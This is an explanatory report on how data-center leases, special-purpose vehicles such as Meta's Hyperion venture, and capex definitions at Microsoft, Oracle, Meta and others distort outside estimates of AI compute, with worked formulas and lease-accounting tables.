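# How leases, off-balance-sheet vehicles and supplier financing distort outside estimates of AI compute

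## How outsiders estimate AI compute, and where company accounts come in

AI compute is the computing power of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. A developer's compute limits how many experiments its staff can run and how many AI systems it can run on research at once. Developers rarely publish how much compute they have. According to the research group Epoch AI in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, that has disclosed its capacity year by year. OpenAI gave the figures in gigawatts of electric power.

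Most of the chips that AI developers use belong to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The biggest owners are the hyperscalers, meaning Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. By Epoch AI's count, they held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The next-largest owners are the neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud.

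Chips differ in speed, so estimates need a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the 8-bit arithmetic speed of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ from them.

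### What company accounts record

Public companies in the United States file quarterly and annual accounts with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The cash flow statement shows the cash that came in and went out during the period, including capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and what it owes, its liabilities, on a given date. Under accounting rules, some binding commitments do not yet count as liabilities, such as a lease on a data center that is still under construction. Companies disclose these off-balance-sheet commitments in the footnotes, the explanatory notes that follow the main tables. The company still has to pay them, but a reader who looks only at capex will miss them.

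Companies define capex differently, mainly because they count finance leases in different ways. Accounting rules treat these leases much like purchases in instalments. A finance lease commits a company to years of payments but, as Epoch AI notes, involves little cash at signing. Epoch AI compared the definitions hyperscalers use on their earnings calls and found that Microsoft includes the full value of new finance leases, as well as equipment it has not yet paid for. Meta counts finance leases only as it repays the principal, while Alphabet and Oracle count only cash paid for property and equipment. Amazon's filings tag cash purchases and new finance leases separately, so outsiders who want a combined figure add the two. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* does this.

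Suppose Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Oracle each took a data center on a 15-year finance lease worth $10 billion. Microsoft's capex would rise by $10 billion in the quarter when the lease began. Meta's would rise each quarter by the principal repaid, which averages about $170 million a quarter over the 15 years. Alphabet's and Oracle's would not change.

Companies still defined capex differently in the guidance they gave investors in 2026. Meta (2026) forecast capex of $130–145 billion for the year, "including principal payments on finance leases". The data company FactSet (2026) observed in July that Microsoft's guidance was above analysts' estimates because Microsoft includes finance leases.

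Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* avoids this problem by adding up two tagged items from each company's filings, cash spent on property and new finance leases, instead of using the headline figures. On that measure, the five hyperscalers spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. As Epoch acknowledges, the total leaves out operating leases, which work more like ordinary rentals, so it understates the capacity the companies have taken on.

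### Four routes from public figures to chips

Chip makers publish their revenue, and revenue divided by price gives a number of chips. That is the chip-sales route:

chips a buyer owns = supplier's revenue ÷ average price × buyer's share of sales

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates that Nvidia sold 4.2 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and its successor, the H200), based on revenue of about $126 billion and an average price of about $30,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the number sold outside China through October 2025 at 4 million. For the Blackwell generation that followed, Epoch's estimate was about 15 percent below Huang's figure of 3 million. The total is therefore fairly reliable, but splitting it among buyers is harder because Nvidia says little more than that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue.

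The capex route starts from the buyer's side:

chips bought = capex × share spent on chips ÷ average price

Meta's capex in 2025 was $72 billion. At $36,000 per Nvidia chip, Meta bought 600,000 chips if it spent 30 percent of that on them, and 800,000 if it spent 40 percent. The estimate depends on this share, which hyperscalers do not publish. Microsoft has come closer than most. Its capex in the quarter to September 2025 was $34.9 billion, and its finance chief said that roughly half went on processors, as Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported. But that half includes ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and also covers replacements for worn-out servers. The other half went on assets with a life of 15 years or more, including finance leases on large data-center sites. Amazon's figure is even harder to interpret because a large minority of it pays for warehouses and other retail infrastructure,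 and Google spends heavily on chips of its own design.

Electricity offers a way in that does not depend on anyone's spending:

compute = IT power × H100-equivalents per megawatt

IT power is the peak electricity draw of a data center's computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 by multiplying 1,377 megawatts of IT power by 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents. The megawatt figure comes from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity for OpenAI's own investors, so Epoch widened its error range. The evidence is better for individual sites, because analysts can work out a data center's power from satellite images, permits and company statements. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with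 an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

The main risk in estimating compute from power is that companies do not always make clear whether they mean the power drawn by a whole facility or by its computing equipment alone. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility draws 20 to 50 percent more. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch thinks there is a 90 percent chance that this figure covers computing equipment alone, which would imply about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If it covers the whole facility, the total could be little more than a million.

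Developers that rent their chips also leave a trail in their cloud bills:

compute = annual cloud spending ÷ (price per H100-equivalent-hour × 8,760)

The last number is the hours in a year. Epoch uses this route for Anthropic at the end of 2024: $3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) gives about 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 145,000 to 298,000. The $3.58 billion is a yearly rate as of that December, which Epoch inferred from press reports of $2.5 billion spent in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. A company growing that fast spends far more in December than its average for the year suggests, so the shape of the growth curve matters as well as the totals. (The bill has kept growing. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic close to $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.)

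The best available test is to compare estimates based on cloud spending and on power capacity for the same developer, and the results are mixed. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents and power gives 1.74 million. A year earlier the two estimates were further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000. Anthropic's inputs are harder to reconcile. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, but its estimated power capacity was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip, or that the two figures may rest on different accounting.

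### What Epoch's three datasets measure

Epoch publishes separate estimates of how many AI chips suppliers have sold, which companies own them and which developers use them. The sales dataset counts chips that have been delivered and are ready to install, whether or not they are running. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides revenue by price. It uses the same method for Google's TPUs, based on the revenue of their supplier, Broadcom, and relies on the volumes Amazon discloses for its Trainium chips. The cumulative total was around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

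Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides those sales among companies and credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. To divide Nvidia's sales among hyperscalers, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owners data starts with Nvidia's statements about its customers and analysts' estimates of each hyperscaler's share. These put Microsoft at about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024, Meta at 11, and Amazon and Google at 8 each. The *Methodology* uses capex only afterwards, to check the result.

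After this check, Epoch changed some numbers, raising Meta's share for 2025 from 11 percent to about 13 percent. At 11 percent, spending on Nvidia would have fallen as a proportion of Meta's capex in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI, which Epoch thought unlikely. Epoch also estimated purchases directly from capex and got 11 percent for Meta and 18 percent for Microsoft. These estimates are imprecise, but close enough to the analysts' figures to be reassuring.

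Oracle's leases distort estimates of its chip purchases based on capex. Its capex of roughly $35 billion was about half of Meta's, and that ratio alone implied that Oracle accounted for about 6 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue. But Oracle told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex buys equipment, while leases cover its data centers' land, buildings and power. A dollar of Oracle's capex therefore buys more chips than a dollar of Meta's. Epoch settled on 7 to 8 percent, partly for this reason and partly because Oracle's capex seemed more focused on AI. The capex ratio alone would have put Oracle's purchases some 15 to 25 percent below Epoch's estimate.

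Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers has available for research, training and serving customers. It relies on different evidence for each developer because each discloses different information.

| Developer | Main route | Estimate for end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power, checked against cloud spending | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
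| Google DeepMind | Chip sales to Google, times DeepMind's share | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Power; cloud spending for 2024 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Chip sales to Meta, times the lab's share, plus rented chips | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI | Chips at its own data centers, plus a small rented amount | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) |

The Google DeepMind row shows how the datasets build on one another. Epoch starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes 69 percent of them were running, and assigns 46 percent of those to DeepMind, which leaves 1.58 million. The ownership figure has a decent basis in chip sales. DeepMind's share could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 67 percent, and Epoch says that estimating it involves a good deal of guesswork. Uncertainty about that share widens the range of the final estimate more than anything in Google's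 accounts does.

Epoch doesn't rely mainly on capex for any of the five, so off-balance-sheet financing can distort its figures less than it would an estimate built directly on capex. If a separate legal entity buys the chips in place of Meta, Nvidia still books the sale and the world total stays right, but the chips may be attributed to the wrong company. Estimates based on power are more reliable still in this respect, because a building draws the same electricity whoever owns it, although someone still has to identify the tenant.

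### The chain from chip maker to developer

A chip usually passes through several companies before an AI developer uses it. Nvidia often sells its chips to a server builder such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro, and books the revenue when it delivers them. A cloud company buys the finished servers and installs them in a building that someone else may own. The developer then rents computing time from the cloud company.

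Stargate Abilene, a large campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, has most of these links. Crusoe, a data-center developer, and the investment firm Blue Owl own all or part of the site. Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, and owes no rent until the landlord hands over a finished building. OpenAI has no known stake in the site. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 510,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026. In company accounts, the chips would appear in Nvidia's revenue, the servers in Oracle's capex, and the building on its owners' books. OpenAI's accounts would show only a bill for cloud services.

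Leases make it harder to connect a data center to the cloud company that uses it. The tenant's capex may omit the building, or include it only when the lease begins, which can be long after the tenant signed. A special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity set up to own one project and borrow against it, obscures the connection further because few outsiders follow the entity that owns the campus. Meta's Hyperion data center will have outside co-owners, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has them.

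Lenders come in between the server builder and the cloud company. Some companies borrow against their chips, and some rent chips from a vehicle that bought them with borrowed money. The renter's capex never includes the purchase, even though the chips are running in its racks.

Outside estimates can go wrong even at the link between the chip maker and its customers, which looks like the most reliable one. Nvidia invests directly in neoclouds, partly to keep a few hyperscalers from dominating its market. When a neocloud buys chips with that money, the chips are real, but an outsider can count the money twice, once as Nvidia's investment and again as the neocloud's capex.

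Among AI developers, the line between compute suppliers and their customers has started to blur. Meta owns a huge fleet and signed deals in late 2025 to rent more. SpaceX, which has its own frontier developer, agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again to its own customers, so the cost of a single chip can appear in a neocloud's capex, Microsoft's cloud costs and a developer's cloud bill.

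## Data-center leases and when they reach the accounts

A company that leases a data center commits to years of rent on the day it signs. Under ASC 842, the US accounting standard for leases, that commitment stays off the balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building, often two or three years later. The building may never appear in the tenant's capex. These rules help explain why two companies running the same number of chips can report very different capex.

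### Which contracts count as leases

Under ASC 842, a contract is a lease if it gives the customer control of a specific asset for a period of time, meaning that the customer gets nearly all the benefit of the asset and can decide how to use it. A hyperscaler that takes a whole data hall and fills it with its own servers easily meets both conditions.

Most cloud contracts do not count as leases. When a developer buys computing time, the cloud company usually decides which machines do the work and can swap one for another, so the developer controls no particular chip. The developer records the bill as an operating expense and reports no capex or lease liability. If the contract sets a minimum spend, the unpaid part may appear in a footnote as a purchase commitment. But a developer that reserves specific racks, which the provider has no practical right to replace, may have to treat the contract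 as a lease of those racks.

Outsiders therefore have to read more than the lease footnote. In its annual report for the year to May 2026, Oracle (2026) disclosed $19 billion of new five-year purchase commitments for "cloud infrastructure assets", separately from its leases.

A lease is a finance lease if it passes any one of five tests:

- It transfers ownership to the tenant.
- It includes a purchase option that the tenant is reasonably certain to use.
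- It runs for most of the asset's remaining life.
- It commits the tenant to payments worth nearly all of the asset's value.
- It covers an asset so specialized that the landlord would have no other use for it.

Companies commonly take "most" to mean 75 percent and "nearly all" to mean 90 percent. Any other lease is an operating lease. Leases of both types go on the balance sheet when they begin. Some companies count finance leases toward capex, but none count operating leases.

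### From signing to exit

| Stage | Tenant's capex | Tenant's balance sheet | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing and construction | Nothing for the building | Nothing | All future rent, as a signed lease not yet started |
| Commencement | Operating lease: nothing. Finance lease: full value at Microsoft, nothing at Alphabet or Oracle | An asset (the right to use the building) and a liability (the rent owed) | The lease moves into the schedule of payments on current leases |
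| Rent period | Servers and chips; at Meta, also repaid finance-lease principal | The liability shrinks as the tenant pays | Remaining payments, year by year |
| Renewal | Nothing for an operating lease | A new liability for the added years | The added payments |
| Exit | Nothing | The liability ends | Any guarantee the tenant still owes on |

When a company signs a data-center lease that has not yet started, the lease appears in its accounts only in a footnote giving the undiscounted total of future payments. That footnote can come out after the headline results. Bryant (2025), in *Oracle’s $248 Billion Rent is Next AI ‘Bombshell'*, pointed out that in December 2025 Oracle published its earnings and held its call with analysts a day before its full quarterly report disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not started. The figure had grown by almost $150 billion since September.

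The landlord pays for construction. If the landlord is a private developer that publishes no accounts, the cost of the building appears in no company's public capex. However, a tenant that controls the site during construction must record the unfinished building as its own. The credit-rating agency Moody's noted in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that hyperscalers will not take control of some of these sites for two to three years, and will generally buy the chips and other equipment only then.

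Commencement is the date on which the tenant gains control of the building. Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026) describes the usual treatment, in which the tenant records a liability equal to the rent discounted at roughly the interest rate it would pay to borrow. Discounting makes a big difference over a long lease. Oracle owed $41.9 billion of future rent on the operating leases that had begun by May 2026, but the liability on its balance sheet was $30.2 billion. It had signed another $260 billion of leases that had not started. Assuming level rent for 17 years and Oracle's discount rate of 5.7 percent, these would add about $165 billion to its liabilities as they begin. Comparing an undiscounted footnote total with a balance-sheet figure exaggerates how fast a company is growing.

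Once the tenant has the building, it buys servers, and the cost of the chips appears in its capex. Rent on an operating lease is included in operating expenses, alongside salaries and electricity. Payments on a finance lease are split into interest and principal, and the principal appears in the financing section of the cash flow statement. Outsiders can't tell from either kind of payment how full the building is. A tenant starts recording the cost of an operating lease at commencement, for example, even if the racks are still empty.

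ASC 842 lets a tenant count the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70 percent. By that threshold, a tenant that puts the chance at 65 percent counts none of that rent.

Two tenants of identical buildings can therefore report very different commitments. If each pays $1 billion a year, a tenant with a 16-year lease discloses $16 billion. A tenant with a four-year lease and options to stay for 20 years discloses only $4 billion, unless it is reasonably certain to renew.

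Data-center leases in the United States used to run for 10 to 15 years, but Moody's found that companies are moving toward shorter initial terms with renewal options because of AI. Key components in a data center last four to six years, so a tenant deciding whether to renew must also decide whether to replace its hardware. This makes it easy to argue that renewal is uncertain. Landlords often accept the shorter term because the tenant guarantees part of the building's value, as Meta did for its Hyperion campus, where the leases have initial terms of four years.

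The leases Oracle has signed but not yet started run for 15 to 19 years, so a dollar of commitments in its footnote represents less capacity than a dollar in the footnote of a company with four-year terms. Ranking companies by these totals is therefore a poor guide to which will have the most data-center space.

Renewals can also lead outsiders to overestimate capacity. A company that renews a lease adds the extra years of rent to its lease assets and liabilities, even though no new building has opened. An outsider who treats every addition to lease assets as new capacity would count the same building twice.

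### How longer building lives cut Microsoft's capex

Whether a lease counts as an operating or finance lease depends partly on the company's own assumptions. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it would assume its data centers last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease used to cover a new building's entire assumed life, which made it a finance lease. The same lease term now covers 60 percent, below the usual 75 percent threshold, so the lease is an operating lease unless it meets another test for a finance lease.

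As a result, Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for calendar 2026 to about $175 billion, from $190 billion according to CFO Dive. Its investment plans had not otherwise changed. The new assumption took effect only in July, so the $15 billion reduction comes from six months of leases, and the effect on a full year could be larger.

Anyone who estimates chip purchases from Microsoft's capex now has to change the share that goes to equipment. In the quarter to June 2026, about two-thirds of Microsoft's capex bought short-lived assets, mainly AI and ordinary processors. Two-thirds of $190 billion is about $127 billion. Two-thirds of $175 billion is about $117 billion, although Microsoft plans to buy just as much equipment. To keep the estimate at $127 billion, the share would have to rise to about 72 percent.

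Epoch AI's measure of hyperscaler spending, which adds cash purchases to new finance leases, has the same problem. It will show slower growth at Microsoft than it would have under the old assumption, even if Microsoft opens the same number of buildings.

### How much the hyperscalers have signed

Moody's calculated that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had $969 billion in undiscounted lease commitments at their latest reporting dates around the end of 2025. The total covers leases of all kinds, including data centers.

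| Undiscounted lease payments, $ billion | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating leases already begun | 172 | 202 |
| Finance leases already begun | 62 | 105 |
| Signed leases not yet started | 231 | 662 |

Commitments on leases that had begun rose by about 31 percent, while those on leases that had not yet begun almost tripled. Balance sheets therefore reflected only a small part of the expansion. Oracle probably accounted for more than a third of the $662 billion, since it had disclosed $248 billion in December. That proportion is far larger than its share of chip purchases because Oracle leases nearly all of its data centers and signs for 15 years or more.

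Signed leases that have not started have roughly doubled since then, from $662 billion to about $1.3 trillion. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, an article for the newsletter Second Order, calculated the newer figure from the five companies' latest filings in November 2026. Meta's figure had grown by 27.5 percent in a single quarter and Alphabet's by 53.2 percent. The $969 billion is not comparable because it also includes leases that had already begun.

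The five companies' figures do not all cover the same things. Nearly all of Oracle's figure relates to data centers, and Microsoft describes its own as "primarily for datacenters". Meta includes energy infrastructure, network infrastructure and space in shared facilities. Amazon gives one line, split by year, which may also include property leased for its retail business.

Microsoft's total of leases that had not started more than tripled in a single fiscal year, from $92.7 billion at the end of June 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) to $329.1 billion a year later, according to The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln*. Microsoft must have signed more than the $236 billion difference, because leases drop out of the total as they begin. But the trade outlet BTW Media noted that some of the leases still depend on conditions in the contracts, so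 part of the total may never turn into data centers.

Some published figures for "hidden" AI debt are larger. *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a study of the same five companies by the newspaper Nikkei. Nikkei's July figure exceeds even the November lease total, so it must include other obligations. It probably includes many of the leases as well, so adding the two figures would count those leases twice.

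### What capex buys when someone else owns the building

Leasing changes both how much capex a company reports and what each dollar of it buys. Suppose a campus costs $100, with $65 for equipment and $35 for the building. A company that owns the whole campus reports $100 of capex, while one that buys the same equipment but has the building on an operating lease reports $65.

An outsider who assumes that equipment makes up 65 percent of capex gets the owner right, at 65. For the tenant, the same assumption gives 65 percent of 65, or about 42. The tenant really has 65 of equipment, so the estimate is 35 percent too low. If the tenant leases only some of its buildings, the error shrinks in proportion:

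underestimate = building's share of total cost × share of buildings leased

If a company leases half its buildings, the estimate of its equipment spending is 17.5 percent too low. Someone who assumes that an owner spends all its capex on equipment, as a tenant does, overestimates instead, putting the owner's equipment spending at 100 rather than 65, which is 54 percent too high.

Leases distort growth rates more. If a company builds and equips its own campus one year and equips two leased campuses the next, its equipment purchases might double from 65 to 130 while its capex rises only 30 percent, from 100 to 130. An outsider watching capex would conclude that the expansion was slowing.

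The 65 to 35 split is invented, but Microsoft's accounts show about the same split. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the original cost of the servers, network equipment and software on its books rose by $83 billion, and that of its buildings by $45 billion, according to its annual report (Microsoft, 2026). These figures are net of anything Microsoft retired during the year, and they include ordinary servers as well as AI servers.

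Oracle is the closest real case to the tenant in the example. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Oracle's capex rose from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026. That year Oracle also added $18.2 billion of operating-lease assets and $4.9 billion of finance-lease assets, mostly for data centers. Oracle counts neither in capex, and including them would raise the year's figure by about 42 percent.

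This is partly why Epoch AI raised Oracle's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-center sales from 6 percent to 7 to 8 percent. If Oracle owned no buildings and the companies in the comparison owned all of theirs, the invented split would raise the share further, to about 9 percent (6 ÷ 0.65). But Meta and Microsoft also lease some of their buildings, so their capex leaves out part of the cost too, and a smaller correction makes sense. Epoch set its figure by judgment rather than by formula. It gave Oracle a wider error range than the other hyperscalers because few analysts have estimated Oracle's chip purchases.

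The correction may need to change as Oracle's contracts do. In some of its large AI contracts, customers pay Oracle in advance for the chips or supply chips they bought themselves. By June 2026, Oracle put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in these contracts at $75 billion. Oracle's capex includes the chips it buys with customers' advance payments but not the chips customers supply, even though those also run in its data centers. Because Oracle gives only the combined figure, an outsider cannot tell how many chips its capex leaves out.

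### What a signed lease reveals about future compute

Signed leases show outsiders early how much data-center space a company intends to have. Oracle's $260 billion in signed leases, spread over an average of 17 years, comes to about $15 billion a year. In the year to May 2026, it paid about $2.5 billion in rent on operating leases. Its annual rent will be several times larger once all the signed leases have begun, which will be in its 2029 fiscal year if construction goes to plan.

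Turning rent into power takes one more number:

capacity in megawatts = annual rent ÷ annual rent per megawatt

If Oracle pays $2 million a year per megawatt of IT power, its leases that have not yet started would cover about 7.6 gigawatts. At $1.5 million, they would cover about 10 gigawatts. Both rents are assumptions, and the real figure depends on the location and on what the landlord provides. A bare building rents for much less than one with power and cooling installed. The calculation still gives a rough sense of the scale of these sites, which capex does not yet reflect because Oracle has not bought most of the equipment for them.

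The same method barely works for Microsoft, because its unstarted leases have terms of one to 20 years and it doesn't disclose the average. If the dollar-weighted average were five years, the $329.1 billion would mean about $66 billion of rent a year. At 15 years, it would mean about $22 billion, and the capacity estimate would also be a third as large.

Lease start dates are also vague. The leases in Microsoft's June 2026 total start between its 2027 and 2033 fiscal years, and Meta's latest disclosure gives a range from late 2026 through 2036. A lease begins only when the landlord delivers a usable building, so any delay in construction or in connecting the power pushes the date back. The tenant then has to install and test its equipment, and the time this takes also varies. In its largest regions, Microsoft has nearly halved the time between delivery and use of new AI chips over the past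 year.

A lease on a building also leaves open which chips will go into it. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in July that processors have shorter lead times than buildings, and that Microsoft could slow its purchases if demand changed. Epoch used 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025, but a building that opens in 2029 will probably hold newer chips that do more computing with the same power. Applying the 2025 ratio would probably underestimate the building's compute if the tenant fills it, but could overestimate it if demand weakens and the tenant leaves some halls empty.

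The lease footnote also doesn't show who will use the compute. A hyperscaler can run its own products in a leased building, rent the machines to a frontier developer, or serve thousands of ordinary businesses. Nearly 90 percent of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier developers. That revenue includes office software, which needs much less computing power per dollar than training an AI model, so the developers' share of Microsoft's chips could be well above 10 percent. But an outsider who credited all of Microsoft's new space to OpenAI would greatly overestimate what OpenAI will have.

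## Campuses owned by special-purpose vehicles

A company that leases a data center usually rents from a developer that has raised its own money. Meta has started to create the entities it rents from. It begins building a campus, transfers the unfinished site to a special-purpose vehicle mostly owned by an investment firm, and rents the whole site back when the buildings are ready. Meta first did this in October 2025 with Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

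### How Meta and Blue Owl split Hyperion

Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Meta contributed land and buildings already under construction, and Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion, which left Blue Owl's funds with 80 percent of the venture and Meta with 20 percent. This split implies that Meta's contribution was worth about $4.75 billion, most of which Meta had presumably counted as capex during construction.

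The owners agreed to cover the total development cost, about $27 billion, in proportion to their stakes. That comes to about $21.6 billion for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.

Blue Owl's funds hold their stake through a company called Beignet Investor, which sold $27.3 billion of bonds to PIMCO, a large bond manager, and other investors. CreditSights' *Convergence or Collision* lists an interest rate of 6.681 percent and a maturity date of May 2049. Beignet borrowed more than Blue Owl's share of the construction cost, probably in part because it has to pay interest of about $1.8 billion a year for years before Meta's rent begins in 2029. The debt is therefore only a rough guide to what the buildings cost.

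| Party | Part in the deal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Owns 20 percent, manages construction and the property, rents the whole campus | Paying rent on space it doesn't need, and covering a fall in the campus's value if it leaves |
| Blue Owl's funds | Own 80 percent through Beignet | Losing their investment if the campus earns too little after Meta leaves |
| PIMCO and other bond investors | Lent $27.3 billion to Beignet | Not getting all their money back if rent, Meta's guarantee and the campus's value fall short |

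Lenders competed hard for the deal, and Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) attributed much of their interest to a guarantee from Meta on the campus's value. The credit-rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's rating. According to The Information, S&P's analysts thought the project was fairly risky on its own but safer with Meta's backing.

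### The lease and the guarantee

Meta's leases start in 2029. Each has a first term of four years, with options to renew for a total of up to 20 years. The first term will cost about $12.31 billion:

$12.31 billion ÷ 4 years ≈ $3.08 billion a year

$3.08 billion × 20 years ≈ $61.5 billion

If rent stayed constant, the full 20 years would cost five times the commitment Meta discloses. The real total could be higher or lower, because rents may change and Meta may leave early.

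If Beignet still owed $27.3 billion in 2029 and put all its rent toward the debt, it would owe about $22 billion when the four-year first term ended. The bonds mature about when a 20-year lease would end, so the lenders need either a tenant for most of that period or someone to cover the shortfall.

Meta agreed to cover some of the loss through a residual value guarantee, which applies for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and the property is then worth less than an agreed sum, Meta pays the shortfall, provided certain other conditions are met. The agreed sums total about $28 billion at first and decline over time. Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus after four years, when the total has fallen to $25 billion. Meta would pay $7 billion if the campus were worth $18 billion, and nothing if it were worth $25 billion or more.

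The initial guarantee is slightly larger than Beignet's debt, which suggests that Meta and Blue Owl sized it with the lenders in mind. The guarantee runs out at the end of year 16, which would also be Meta's last chance to leave before year 20 if renewals come every four years.

In March 2026 Meta put its maximum loss on the venture at $45.99 billion. That includes the first term's rent, the full guarantee, Meta's existing investment and the money it still has to contribute. Meta would lose that much only if the campus became worthless. An outsider who found this figure, the $28 billion guarantee, the $27.3 billion of bonds, the $27 billion development cost and the $12.3 billion lease in separate places could mistake them for separate investments, although all five concern the same buildings.

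### Does Meta control the venture?

If accounting rules required Meta to consolidate the venture, meaning to include it in its own accounts, Meta would report the campus as its own property and the venture's construction spending as its own capex. Owning only 20 percent does not settle the matter. The venture is a variable interest entity, a type of entity in which voting shares are a poor guide to who is really in charge. Under US rules, a company must consolidate such an entity if it meets both of these conditions:

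- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- It has to absorb losses, or has a right to gains, that could be significant to the entity.

Accountants call a company the "primary beneficiary" of a venture if it has both power over the venture and exposure to its losses and gains. Meta almost certainly has the exposure, since it owns a fifth of the venture and has guaranteed up to $28 billion of its value. The dispute is over whether it also has the power.

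Meta concluded that the most important decisions are about remarketing the campus, which means negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Because Meta does not control those decisions, it says it is not the primary beneficiary.

There is a good case for this view. Meta has committed to renting for only four years, while the buildings should last for decades. While Meta is the tenant, its rent is fairly predictable, and day-to-day management of the property probably has little effect on it. The owners' long-run return depends much more on what the next tenant or buyer will pay. Meta manages the construction and the property, but a company can do both for a building someone else owns.

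S&P also decided that Meta's options to leave gave it enough flexibility to justify not consolidating the site. S&P said that the site's importance to Meta's business would normally be a reason to consolidate it, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026).

Critics among investors and lawmakers say Meta's expertise in AI data centers gives it control in practice, according to Villpress' *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. Blue Owl is an investment firm, while Meta builds and runs the campus and will be its only tenant.

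I think the critics' case is stronger if it rests on the lease rather than on expertise. Meta considers Blue Owl's power over remarketing decisive, but that power matters only if Meta leaves, and Meta decides whether to leave. If Blue Owl then finds a poor tenant or gets a bad price, Meta's guarantee may cover much of the loss. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column, argued that leaving the debt off Meta's balance sheet is hard to reconcile with the risk that the bond investors believed they were taking.

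Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the company's treatment but listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a label for areas that required especially difficult judgment. EY called the decision "especially challenging" to assess.

The label means that the answer depended on a close judgment about which decisions matter most, not that EY found an error. Another company with similar contracts could reasonably decide the other way and report much higher capex.

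### Why neither the renewals nor the guarantee is a liability

The leases appear only in Meta's footnotes until they begin in 2029. Meta will then record a liability for the first four years of rent, but possibly not for the other 16 years or for the guarantee.

The gap comes from two separate thresholds. The first is the "reasonably certain" test for renewals, which is a bar of about 70 percent. The second is for the guarantee, where Meta records a payment only if it is "probable". Moody's explains that a payment depends on Meta leaving and the campus then being worth less than the agreed sum. If leaving is not probable, Meta doesn't have to record anything for the guarantee, however far the campus's value falls.

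Suppose there is a 65 percent chance that Meta will renew each time, and that renewals come every four years. The chance of renewal is too low for Meta to count the extra rent. The chance of leaving, 35 percent, is too low for it to record the guarantee. Yet its expected rent over the 20 years is well above the first term's $12.3 billion:

$12.31 billion × (1 + 0.65 + 0.65² + 0.65³ + 0.65⁴) ≈ $31 billion

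US accounting rules generally require companies to record financial guarantees at fair value when they give them, but exempt residual value guarantees that are part of a lease, as Meta's is. In its accounts for 2025, Meta said that payments under the guarantee were not probable and that it had recorded no liability.

Moody's and S&P disagree about how to treat this when assessing Meta's debt. Moody's argues that Meta's recorded liability is unlikely to reflect two plausible outcomes: Meta stays and pays more rent, or it leaves and makes a large payment under the guarantee. Moody's may therefore add an amount of its own to Meta's debt. David Gonzales, a Moody's analyst, told IFR that the accounting did not match the deal's expected economics.

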